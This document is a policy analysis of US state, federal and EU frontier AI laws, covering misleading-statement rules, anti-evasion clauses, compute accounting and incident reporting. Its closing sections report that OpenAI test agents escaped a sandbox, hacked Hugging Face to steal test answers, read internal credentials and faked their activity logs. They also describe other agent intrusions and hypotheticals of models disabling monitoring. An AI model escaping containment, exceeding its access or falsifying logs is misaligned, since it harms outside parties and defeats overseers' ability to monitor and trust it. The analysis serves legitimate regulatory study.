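The exception requires both, so sincerity alone is not enough. A developer who honestly announces, without proper testing, that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon would not have violated the first version but may violate the amended one. In practice, the amended rule is close to a negligence standard.

Dropping the word "omissions" favours the developer. Leaving out a fact can still make a statement misleading, but a developer that says nothing has made no statement. The US Supreme Court drew a similar line for securities law in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), holding that investors could sue over half-truths, but not pure silence, under a rule on misleading statements. Drafters can cover omissions explicitly. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would require developers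 that make certain agreements with federal agencies to certify this to the state, and would make it a violation "to omit a material fact" from the certification.

The amended rule is also limited by subject. A false statement about the cause of an incident that injured one technician may not count as a statement about catastrophic risk, because that term requires much greater harm. A false figure for training compute is even further from the subject. A company that publicly claims to have used 9 × 10^25 operations when it used twice as many has lied about whether the law covers it, but perhaps not about catastrophic risk. New York could still penalise it for any report it failed to file, if it is a large developer. In all three states the ban covers every frontier developer, but the main penalty sections, such as the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025),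 apply only to large ones.

The federal wording is better at covering reports that are accurate but misleading. Suppose a transparency report accurately describes an outside test that a model passed but leaves out two that it failed. The report gives a false impression even if every sentence is true, and the government would not have to show that the error was material. It would still have to show that the developer knew the impression was false, and a developer that knew this could rarely claim good faith. The good-faith exception may matter mostly for harmless inaccuracies, such as a rounded number, which the bill would otherwise forbid.

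Suppose a developer's incident report says that a model tried to disable its monitoring but omits that the model succeeded. The omission would violate the first RAISE bill if the company knew. Under the amended Act, the state need not prove knowledge, and the omission probably makes the report misleading about catastrophic risk, because this kind of incident is defined partly by increased catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act's rule would not apply, because this is an incident report.

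The general federal law on lying to agencies would fill some of that gap. It also makes it a crime to conceal a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device", but courts have required a legal duty to disclose the fact. The law is therefore little help against a developer that arranges its affairs so that no duty seems to arise.

The same bill sets stricter rules for other reports. Very large developers must respond to the findings of outside assessors, and a "material misrepresentation or omission" in that response is a violation whether or not they knew of it. Assessors violate the bill only if they knowingly misrepresent or omit something. It is hard to see why a response to an assessor should have a rule of its own when an incident report has none. This may be an oversight, which the sponsors could correct in their revision.

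The strictest rule applies to the disclosure statement. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act penalise false information in it even if the company didn't know it was false or acted in good faith. In Illinois, the engrossed bill, which is the text as the first chamber of the General Assembly passed it, lets the penalty grow each day until the company corrects the information.

### Clauses aimed at avoidance

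SB 1047 had a clause against corporate structures built to avoid liability. It required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly liable, so that the state could collect the full amount from any of them. This applied only if the companies had structured themselves to "purposely and unreasonably" limit or avoid liability, and the structure would otherwise frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages, or an injunction.

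The word "unreasonably" matters because limiting liability is one of the ordinary reasons for forming a company. The clause was meant for cases such as a subsidiary that owns a dangerous model and has almost no money, while its parent takes the profits. American courts can already hold the parent liable in some such cases, but they are reluctant to. SB 1047 used the word "shall", which would have required them to do so, but only as far as other law allowed.

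A neighbouring clause voided any contract term that waived liability under the bill or shifted it to customers in exchange for access to the developer's products, so a developer could not have used its terms of service to make users pay its fines.

The first RAISE bill copied both clauses almost word for word, and the amended Act has neither. But the corporate clause would have done little for reporting even if it had stayed in the bill. It deals with liability once there is a violation, and sister companies that each stay below the threshold would deny that there was one.

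Article 80 of the EU AI Act comes closer to protecting a report. A system used for a listed purpose, such as hiring, is normally high-risk, but its provider may conclude that it is not, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. If a national authority has good reason to doubt this, it examines the system and, if it finds that the system is high-risk, orders the provider to comply by a deadline. A provider that made an honest mistake can avoid a fine by meeting the deadline, but one that misclassified its system "in order to circumvent" the requirements faces a fine even if it meets the deadline.

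As under the Digital Markets Act, the authority can apply the law without proving motive. It needs evidence of purpose only to punish the original misclassification. Article 80 also indirectly protects incident reporting, because providers must file Article 73 reports for high-risk systems and a wrong classification makes a provider appear exempt.

The EU has no equivalent clause for training compute. The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative, and it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules for general-purpose models or gives misleading information in reply to a formal request. But a provider that divides a training run can still argue that it broke no rule.

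The FRONTIER Act's section on emergency orders has the most thorough language against evasion of any of these texts. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates, their successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts in concert with them, so selling the model to a sister company would not end it. By default, the order would also cover modified versions of the model, such as fine-tuned ones, and later models trained substantially on its outputs, such as smaller models distilled from it. None of this would require proof of intent to evade.

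The same section has a clause against evasion by the government. Federal officials, including the President, could not take any other action with the "purpose or effect" of restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so an agency could not use another power to avoid the bill's hearings and time limits. No comparable clause stops a developer from avoiding a report.

| Law or bill | Clause against evading reports or declarations | Nearest provision |
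|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | None | Ban on materially false or misleading statements |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | None | The same ban; "person" includes groups acting in concert |
| Illinois SB 315 | None | As in New York |
| First RAISE bill (March 2025) | None | Ban on knowing omissions; clause on corporate structures |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | None | Clause on corporate structures |
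| FRONTIER Act | None | Ban on knowingly conveying a false impression; broad emergency orders |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Article 80, indirectly | Fines for deliberate misclassification |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | None | The Commission may designate a model itself |

### Why the clauses are scarce

Drafters may have thought broad definitions made a separate clause unnecessary. This is plausible for divided training projects in New York and Illinois, where "acting in concert" may cover the most obvious case, but not for California, which has no such definition. It also doesn't explain the lack of a clause for incident reporting, because a definition that treats two companies as one doesn't stop a single company that is clearly a frontier developer from deliberately not learning the facts it would have to report.

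The earlier bills are also partial evidence against this explanation. SB 1047 and the first RAISE bill had both the broad definition of "person" and a clause on corporate structures, so their drafters evidently didn't expect the definition to solve every problem. But they meant the clause to help collect money from a company that had already broken the law. Neither bill had a clause against evading reports, so later legislators didn't remove one.

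The other explanation, that drafters left a gap, has stronger evidence. The emergency-order section shows that the FRONTIER Act's drafters could write rules that follow a model through sales and modifications, but they wrote none for the bill's reporting duties. The agreement among the three states is weaker evidence for either explanation than it seems. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as following the same template as the other states' laws, and New York amended its law to match California's more closely. If California's drafters overlooked the problem, the other states may have copied the omission.

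Politics probably contributed to the lack of a broad prohibition on evasion. The California amendments that added the good-faith exception also lowered the maximum penalty and limited some kinds of incidents to those that cause actual harm. The sponsors were making these concessions to get a bill passed a year after a veto, so they had little reason to add a broad new prohibition. They may also have seen no urgent need for one, since the best-known developers could hardly claim to be below the threshold of 10^26 operations. That will be less reassuring as more companies approach the threshold.

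California could easily close some of the gap by restoring the definition of "person" from SB 1047, which its legislature has already passed.

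## How can training compute be counted so that dividing or renaming the work changes nothing?

If California restored that definition, it could treat two sister companies as one developer, but it would still need a rule for which of their computing operations to add together. If the law counts all the computation behind a model, a company gains nothing by dividing the work between subsidiaries, pausing it for a year or calling the second half an upgrade, and the authority usually doesn't have to prove why the company did so.

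A rule that counts all the compute used to train a model, including work by different companies, is feasible because training stores its results in the model's weights. A company that takes over a half-trained model needs its weights, so the total is the same however many companies contribute. Counting is harder when one model is trained on text that another model generated, because no weights are transferred.

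### A model that crosses the threshold in two stages

Suppose a developer plans to train a language model with 5 × 10^11 parameters (weights) on 2 × 10^13 tokens (short pieces of text). If the model uses all its parameters for every token, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, roughly two to process the token and four to work out how the parameter should change. Pre-training, the first stage, therefore takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 operations.

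The developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. This takes another 5 × 10^25 operations. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, just over the American threshold, although each stage alone is well under it.

Even a developer that does all the work itself could dispute this total. In reinforcement learning, the model uses computation to generate attempts before training adjusts its weights. If those attempts account for 3 × 10^25 operations, a rule that counts only the operations that adjust the weights would give a total of 8 × 10^25, and the model would be exempt.

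### What the state laws add together

The formula in New York's amended RAISE Act counts computing for "the original training run". It also counts computing for any "material modifications" that the developer later makes to an earlier model, including by reinforcement learning or fine-tuning. California and Illinois use materially the same formula.

The formula works well for a single developer. Computing "for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes the attempts, so the total is 1.1 × 10^26. Renaming the improved model doesn't change the total, because the computation behind the preceding model still counts. The duty can also apply before the total crosses the threshold, because a developer who has begun training and "intends to use" enough computing power can count as a frontier developer.

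The result is less clear when someone else trained the base model. Suppose company A openly releases a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, and an unrelated company B applies 5 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning to it. The Act counts only modifications that "the developer applies", but it does not limit whose original training run counts. The finished model's total is therefore probably 1.1 × 10^26 operations, which would make it a frontier model. But B is a frontier developer only if it "has used, or intends to use" more than 10^26 operations itself, and it used 5 × 10^25. Under New York's law, the model would then have no frontier developer, and nobody would have to report an incident involving it. The same could happen with a model of almost 2 × 10^26 operations if each company stayed just below the threshold.

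The state could reply that the developer test refers back to the definition of a frontier model, which includes the original run, so B "used" A's computation by building on it. But that stretches the ordinary meaning of "used". The state could more easily argue that a company uses computation that it pays someone else to carry out, just as it uses chips that it rents from a cloud provider. The Act therefore probably covers outsourced training, but not building on an unrelated company's model.

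The U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (FRONTIER Act, 2026) has nearly the same formula. But it defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" above the threshold, without specifying who must have used that computing power. A court could therefore more easily count A's computation against B. It could also decide that a small firm that lightly fine-tunes a huge open model is a frontier developer, which the sponsors are unlikely to have intended.

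The bill also replaces "material modifications" with "substantial modification", which it defines as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. That definition suits the rules on when to publish a new transparency report, but it makes little sense in a formula for adding up operations, because releasing weights takes no training.

### How the European Commission counts

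The EU AI Act applies its threshold to the "cumulative" computation used for training. A recital includes in this total the computation for anything intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model). The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the details. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on these guidelines.

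As a general rule, the Commission wants providers to count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. A provider that generates 100 samples of private training data and trains on the best ten should count the computation used to generate all 100. If it merges the weights of several models, or starts from existing weights, it should also count the computation used to produce those weights.

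The rule on existing weights defeats most ways of dividing a project. Two sister companies could each do half the work on a model of 1.6 × 10^26 operations, but one of them would have to merge the halves or continue from the other's weights. The counted total would be 1.6 × 10^26 either way, and the Commission would not have to ask why they split the work.

Renaming the work doesn't change the count either. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its main pre-training run starts, or has others do on its behalf, as development of the same model. If one company builds a model for another, and the second company puts it on the EU market, the second company is the provider.

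Providers should estimate the total before pre-training begins and notify the Commission if the estimate reaches the threshold. The notice gives the figure to two significant digits and describes how the provider arrived at it. The developer in the worked example would have to declare 1.1 × 10^26 operations before training anything. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's life.

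Providers can calculate compute from the model's design, as above, or from the hardware. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the time in seconds, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed the chips actually reach. For instance, 30,000 chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed, would need about 106 days to perform 1.1 × 10^26 operations. An authority that obtains both figures can check one against the other. All operations count equally whatever their numerical precision, so a provider can't reduce its total by using less precise arithmetic.

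The Commission accepts any estimate that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%. This margin is reasonable for a forecast but causes a problem near the threshold, because a provider that honestly estimates 9 × 10^24 operations may use up to 1.17 × 10^25. A drafter could fix this by requiring a notice whenever the upper end of the range crosses the threshold.

A separate rule covers companies that modify an unrelated company's model. The Commission normally treats the modifier as a provider in its own right only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Company B's reinforcement learning used 83% as much compute as A's pre-training, so B would have to notify the Commission, although it probably has no obligations to New York. If the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant threshold,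 which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

The one-third rule also leaves a gap. If A's model had used 9 × 10^24 operations and B had added 2 × 10^24, the total would be above 10^25, but B would have added only 22%, so normally neither company would have to notify the Commission. With one modifier, a model in this gap can reach about 1.33 × 10^25 operations, a third more than the threshold. Under New York's formula, it can reach nearly twice the threshold. The guidelines don't explain how to count when several companies modify a model in turn. But one-third is only an indicative figure, and the Commission can also designate a model itself.

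The 2025 guidelines appear to be current. A July summary by Mayer Brown (2026) dates them to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the date on the document, but this is probably an error rather than a new version. The Commission has since taken a similar approach to high-risk AI systems. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines count several systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, so that a provider can't avoid the high-risk category by splitting a system up.

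### When one model teaches another

A distilled model, or "student", learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher" without copying its weights, so a rule that counts compute by tracing weights misses the computation used to make the teacher. If the developer in the worked example used its finished model to teach a student that needed only 2 × 10^25 operations of its own, such a rule would count only those operations for the student.

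The Commission does not count the teacher's training toward the student's total, but the provider still counts the compute used to generate private text for training the student. Even without the teacher's training, this student's total is 2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the European threshold.

In New York, the student model is no longer a frontier model because the March 2026 amendment removed the language on distilled models. It is also hard to call the student a "material modification" of its teacher, since it is a separate model, and a court would probably read the deletion as confirming this.

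The developer remains a frontier developer because it trained the teacher, but New York requires it to report only incidents involving its frontier models. Distillation therefore removes the student from incident reporting. If the student used deceptive techniques to escape the developer's monitoring, the developer would not have to report it to the state.

The first of seven principles that Casper, Bailey and Schreier propose in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) is to count everything a project spends on development, including teacher models and discarded versions of the model. Their example is the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million. That figure left out the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, whose cost the company did not publish. They argue that if a law accepted such accounts, developers could shift much of a project's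 compute into activities the law exempts.

Two of the principles are exemptions. Developers don't have to count open resources that others provide for free, because the compute used to make them is often impossible to trace and everyone can use them. But regulators may want to count anything that the same developer released shortly before the project, perhaps within six months. Otherwise a company could remove a half-trained model from its total by publishing it. The second exemption covers work done only to reduce risks to society, provided that it doesn't make the model more capable.

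The remaining principles are to allow reasonable estimates, require itemised reports that an auditor can check, update the rules regularly, and set separate thresholds for cost and compute. A model that exceeds either threshold should fall under the law, because developers can trade money for compute by paying people to write training text, or save money by using more compute to generate it. California's vetoed SB 1047 covered a model only if it exceeded both thresholds, so a developer could have avoided the law by staying below either one.

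| Computation | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private training data, including samples later discarded | Counted | Counted |
| Training a teacher model | Not counted | Counted, unless it is an open model from someone else |
| Failed experiments that only teach the staff something | Not counted | Counted if they belong to the project |
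| Repeating calculations to save memory | Not counted | Counted |
| Testing the finished model | Not counted | Counted, unless its only purpose is to reduce risks to society |
| Training a model to refuse criminal requests | Counted | Not counted if it does not add capabilities |

Casper and colleagues argue from principle and offer no measurements, and they concede that it will sometimes be unclear whether a piece of research belongs to a project. Their position on teacher models is the most useful part for a drafter, because it would stop a developer from training a large model privately and releasing only a small copy. But counting the teacher's compute in full would classify every student of a frontier model as a frontier model, even a tiny one made for a phone. A law could avoid this by counting the teacher's compute only when the student's own training compute exceeds some lower threshold.

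### Who counts as one developer

A rule that produces the right total must also specify who reports it. The EU places this duty on whoever puts the model on the market. The American laws place it on the developer, so they also have to define when several companies count as one developer.

The RAISE Act defines an affiliate as a person controlling, controlled by or under common control with another, "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". This covers parents, subsidiaries and sister companies, however many intermediaries separate them. But the Act uses the term only to add up revenue, not compute. The FRONTIER Act adds up affiliates' revenue and their spending on AI development, but it doesn't add up their compute either.

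The federal bill also defines "affiliate" badly. An affiliate must control another entity "through an intermediary", or be controlled by it or under common control with it through that intermediary. Read literally, this includes a grandparent company but not a parent. If a technology group owns a holding company that owns an AI developer, the group is the developer's affiliate and the holding company is not. If the group owns the developer directly, the two aren't affiliates.

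This matters because a developer is "large" under the bill only if, together with its affiliates, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months. A lab with little revenue could fall outside this category even though its parent company earns billions. A court would probably not read the definition so literally, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding "directly or" when they revise the bill.

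Neither text defines "control", and two independent companies can build a model together under a contract, without shared ownership. To cover such cases, Casper and colleagues treat legal entities in a formal partnership as a single developer. New York's phrase "acting in concert" covers more arrangements because it doesn't require a contract, but it is harder to apply.

A rule for compute should count affiliates together, and also partners that have agreed to work on the same model. Ownership is easy to prove from company records, but partners may have no owner in common. Companies that only build on a model openly released by an unrelated developer would still be counted separately.

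The table applies these definitions to the model in the worked example. The threshold is 10^26 operations for American state and federal outcomes and 10^25 for EU outcomes.

| Arrangement | California | New York and Illinois | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company carries out both stages | 1.1 × 10^26, covered | 1.1 × 10^26, covered | 1.1 × 10^26, covered | 1.1 × 10^26, must notify | 1.1 × 10^26 |
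| A sister company carries out the reinforcement learning | Doubtful | Covered if the two act in concert | Doubtful | 1.1 × 10^26, must notify | 1.1 × 10^26 if they are formal partners |
| An unrelated company applies it to an openly released base model | Frontier model, but probably no frontier developer | Frontier model, but probably no frontier developer | The modifier may be covered | Both companies must notify | 5 × 10^25 for the modifier |
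| The finished model teaches a student | 2 × 10^25, student not covered | 2 × 10^25, student not covered | 2 × 10^25, student not covered | 2 × 10^25, must notify | 1.3 × 10^26 |

### Adjusting for cheaper methods

Two models trained with the same total compute can differ a lot in capability. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine four techniques that make models more capable for the same training compute, and suggest how a law could correct for each. They wrote before the state laws existed, with Executive Order 14110 and the EU AI Act in mind.

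Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning only if it adds more than 15% to the original training compute, whether at once or in instalments. The figure comes from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its compute. Under that formula, reducing the error by 2%, which is about the smallest improvement distinguishable from chance in the data, takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more. The reinforcement learning in the worked example adds 83%, so it would count. As they read SB 1047, the bill would have counted fine-tuning only if the base model was already covered, and the example model would have escaped it.

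The scaling law is weak support for the 15% figure because it describes additional pre-training, while fine-tuning uses different data for a different purpose. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% as much compute as pre-training. The state laws are stricter than this proposal because they set no minimum for fine-tuning.

For distillation and two related ways of reusing a model, the paper assumes that developers can reduce training compute by a factor of up to about ten. It suggests either covering every student model whose teacher is above the threshold or lowering the threshold for students tenfold, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The evidence for the tenfold figure is mixed. In one experiment, a model with several specialised teachers matched one trained from scratch in about a tenth of the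 steps. But several other examples show only that a student was smaller than its teacher, not that it performed as well. Where the paper compares language models at equal performance, the best students needed 60% less compute, a reduction by a factor of 2.5.

A developer can also enlarge an existing model by adding untrained parameters, which the paper calls model expansion. This saves 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos propose a threshold of 5 × 10^25 for expanded models in the United States, or 2 × 10^25 to allow for the largest savings. The 76% figure comes from an image model, and the same study measured savings of 39% and 60% for two language models. All three models were thousands of times smaller than the one in the worked example, so these figures are a poor guide to savings at the scale these laws regulate.

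The last technique is to use more compute at inference, when the model answers a request, for instance by generating many answers and choosing the best. The paper estimates that 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can replace a roughly hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, 10^5 to 10^6 times more compute per request can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase. Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference compute into training compute and add it to the total. Their example mistakenly treats a rise from 10^11 to 10^15 operations per request as three factors of ten instead of four.

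A bigger difficulty is that the same weights can run with little compute for one customer and a lot for another, so a developer would not have a single figure to declare. Pistillo and Villalobos also doubt that the method would always be worthwhile, because it increases the compute needed for every answer. They acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure compute savings.

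They defend the adjustments as fair because equally capable models would face the same duties. But it is hard to justify correcting for four techniques and not for a better algorithm or cleaner data, which Heim and Koessler would call natural progress. Methods also change faster than statutes. The estimates are a good reason to review a threshold often, but they are too uncertain to write into law as fixed discounts.

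### Objections to the measure and to wide counting

Critics argue that compute becomes a less informative measure of a model every year, however carefully developers count it. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, three years of progress is equivalent to a 16-fold increase. A model that needed 10^26 operations in late 2023 would then need only about 6 × 10^24 in late 2026. Pistillo and Villalobos also quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warned that a threshold encourages providers to optimise models to stay below it without making them less dangerous.

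The European Commission planned to review the compute threshold, according to an internal note seen by the news service MLex and reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But by April it had not committed to an update, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

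People who agree that a threshold is out of date may still disagree about whether to raise or lower it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher one to spare local companies. A higher threshold fits the EU AI Act, which targets models that match the most advanced ones, because those use more compute every year. The American laws target a fixed amount of harm, such as more than 50 deaths, so the threshold should fall if a smaller model can now cause that harm. The FRONTIER Act would require a review every two years and let the Under Secretary take better algorithms into account, but it would only allow the threshold to be raised.

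The threshold can be convincingly defended as only a first filter if the law has another way to reach a dangerous model below it. The Commission can designate such a model, but the state laws have no equivalent.

Wide counting, on the other hand, could burden people who do nothing dangerous. Pistillo and Villalobos found that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, listed more than a million of them, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama. If a law counted the compute used to train a base model against everyone who modified it, a student who adjusted a very large open model over a weekend would have to file a declaration.

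The Commission's one-third rule prevents this, and so does New York's requirement that the person has used the computing power. The Commission's rule is better for a law against circumvention because it still covers a company that adds a large share of the work to someone else's model. A drafter can count all the inherited computation when classifying the model and place the duty only on those who contributed substantially to it.

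Casper and colleagues worry that developers will do less safety training if its compute counts towards the threshold. That is possible, but safety training usually uses little compute, and exempting it would give developers a reason to label ordinary training as safety work. To limit this risk, Casper and colleagues would make developers justify each exemption in an auditable report. The Commission's approach, which counts any training that changes the weights and exempts tests that don't make the model more capable, is simpler to enforce.

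An aggregation rule also covers companies that divided a project for ordinary commercial reasons. Being covered doesn't imply wrongdoing, and they only have to file what a single company would have filed. In the EU, a provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones and so poses no systemic risk. It has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue until the Commission accepts the argument. New York's RAISE Act has no such exception, so a developer that passes 10^26 operations has to report incidents even if its model turns out to be weak.

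## How can the duty to report incidents survive not looking, relabelling and delay?

A correct count of compute determines which developers must report incidents, but not which events they must report. In July 2026 a group of AI models broke out of a test and hacked another company, and California officials concluded that the state's law did not require a report.

### The Hugging Face incident under the state laws

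OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit security flaws. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the models to a sandbox, a test environment without internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found an unknown flaw in Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, and OpenAI said five days later that the attack had come from its models.

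According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that an investigation by the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

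Of the three state laws, only California's was in force, but all three have the same four categories of critical safety incident:

- Access to model weights, or their theft, doesn't count unless someone is hurt. Nobody was, so it makes no difference whether any of the 956 secrets gave access to weights.
- Harm from a catastrophic risk is out of the question, because the incident came nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.
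- Loss of control describes the event well, since the agents left the environment built to contain them. But this category also requires an injury.
- Deception of the developer requires no harm. It has other conditions, and here the law is less clear.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, examines those conditions. The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The commentary treats this as arguable, but it was written in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had hidden what they did. METR's finding about the logs makes deception much easier to prove. The behaviour must also have occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This condition is probably also met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a closed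 environment, not deception or attacks on real companies.

The last condition is that the incident "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to satisfy. Better hacking skills make a catastrophe more likely, but so do most improvements in AI, and stealing test answers is far less serious than killing 50 people. One could reply that a model which hacks a company and hides the evidence is close to what legislators feared. Both positions are defensible, and the developer is the first to decide whether the condition is met.

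California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, took the narrow reading. Its deputy director for homeland security, Jonathan Snow, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. No court has ruled on the question. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the incident. The FRONTIER Act would probably cover it too, since it counts loss of control even if nobody is hurt.

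### The same incident under the EU AI Act

In the EU, an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" counts as serious if it causes, even indirectly, death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

This wording suits a hiring program or a medical device better than a general-purpose model. Article 55 requires providers of models to report serious incidents, but the definition of a serious incident refers to systems, meaning products built from models. This mismatch may not matter for Hugging Face, because agents with tools and a task are arguably systems. Whether copying four code repositories seriously harms property is less clear.

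The European Commission takes a wider view of what counts as an incident for models. It has approved a code of practice as a way to comply with the Act, and OpenAI has signed it. The incidents to report under the code include serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, which providers have five days to report. But the code is voluntary and can't change the Act's definition.

Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required the Hugging Face incident to be reported. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable but warns that future incidents may not be. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required the report. Some of the doubt is about whether the Act covers tests of models that are not yet on the market.

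OpenAI notified the Commission anyway, and a Commission spokesman confirmed receipt on 23 July, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. But OpenAI filed no formal report about two events in May, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. In one, its agents used a German website as an improvised message board. In the other, which independent researchers revealed in September, its agents targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. The researchers alleged that the agents also tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest.

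Another incident came to light in Australia the same month. An OpenAI agent researching public medical spending had got past restrictions on a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurer, on 18 June. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), but the government did not hear of the incident until 10 September.

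Euractiv infers that OpenAI may be reading the EU duty narrowly. Even if it is, that is not circumvention, because a company that interprets a vague definition in its own favour has not arranged facts to make the duty seem not to apply. A company that does not report an event outside the definition has not broken the rule at all. OpenAI published the Hugging Face incident when California did not require a report, and it has since called for SB 53 to be strengthened. The definitions are at fault, and a ban on circumvention would not fix them. But a less open company could deliberately exploit the same weaknesses by not looking for incidents, giving them harmless names, reporting them late or splitting them into smaller ones.

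### Not looking

The Australian case shows how long a breach can go unnoticed. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August, 54 days after the breach and 30 days before the notice. A reporting deadline could have shortened only the last 30 of those 84 days.

The first improvement is to replace California's trigger, "discovering" an incident, with the reasonable-belief wording of New York and Illinois. Suppose an engineer sees in a log that a test agent logged in to an outside server with a stolen password, mentions it to a colleague and does nothing more. In New York, the reporting deadline runs from when the engineer learned these facts, even if the company fails to conclude that they amount to an incident. Courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn in the course of their work, though a careful drafter would write this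 into the definition.

The same trigger helps when someone outside the developer discovers the incident. Hugging Face detected the July attack itself, and outside researchers found the activity at RubyGems. If a victim's evidence already supports a reasonable belief, the developer can't postpone its report by saying that it has been unable to confirm the story.

But the reporting deadline still starts only when somebody learns the facts, even in New York. If the engineer never opens the log, it does not start. Courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge under the doctrine of wilful blindness, but only if the company already suspected something. A company that keeps no logs may have no specific suspicion.

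A law can close this gap only by requiring developers to look for incidents. The best evidence for such a duty comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. After the Hugging Face attack, it reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of outside organisations, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. The test environments should have had no internet connection but were misconfigured. Anthropic already had the records and found the incidents because it chose to check. The state reporting rules would not have required it to.

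Existing law partly establishes a duty to detect incidents. Large developers in California must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they identify critical safety incidents. But each developer writes its own framework, so it can make compliance easy by committing to little. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers to "keep track of, document and report" serious incidents, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Keeping track of incidents implies some effort to look for them, but the article sets no standard for that effort.

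A fuller duty could require a large developer to:

- record what its agents do in training, testing and internal use, and keep the records for a fixed period;
- check for outgoing connections from environments that should have none;
- review security alerts within a set number of days;
- search older records when it learns of a new kind of incident, as Anthropic did.

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara, supports two elements of this. It recommends that the law specify which data developers must preserve and require better ways of attributing an agent to the company that runs it. Without such attribution, the victim of an agent's attack doesn't know which company to warn. The brief also recommends that reporting cover training, evaluation and internal use, where all of these incidents began.

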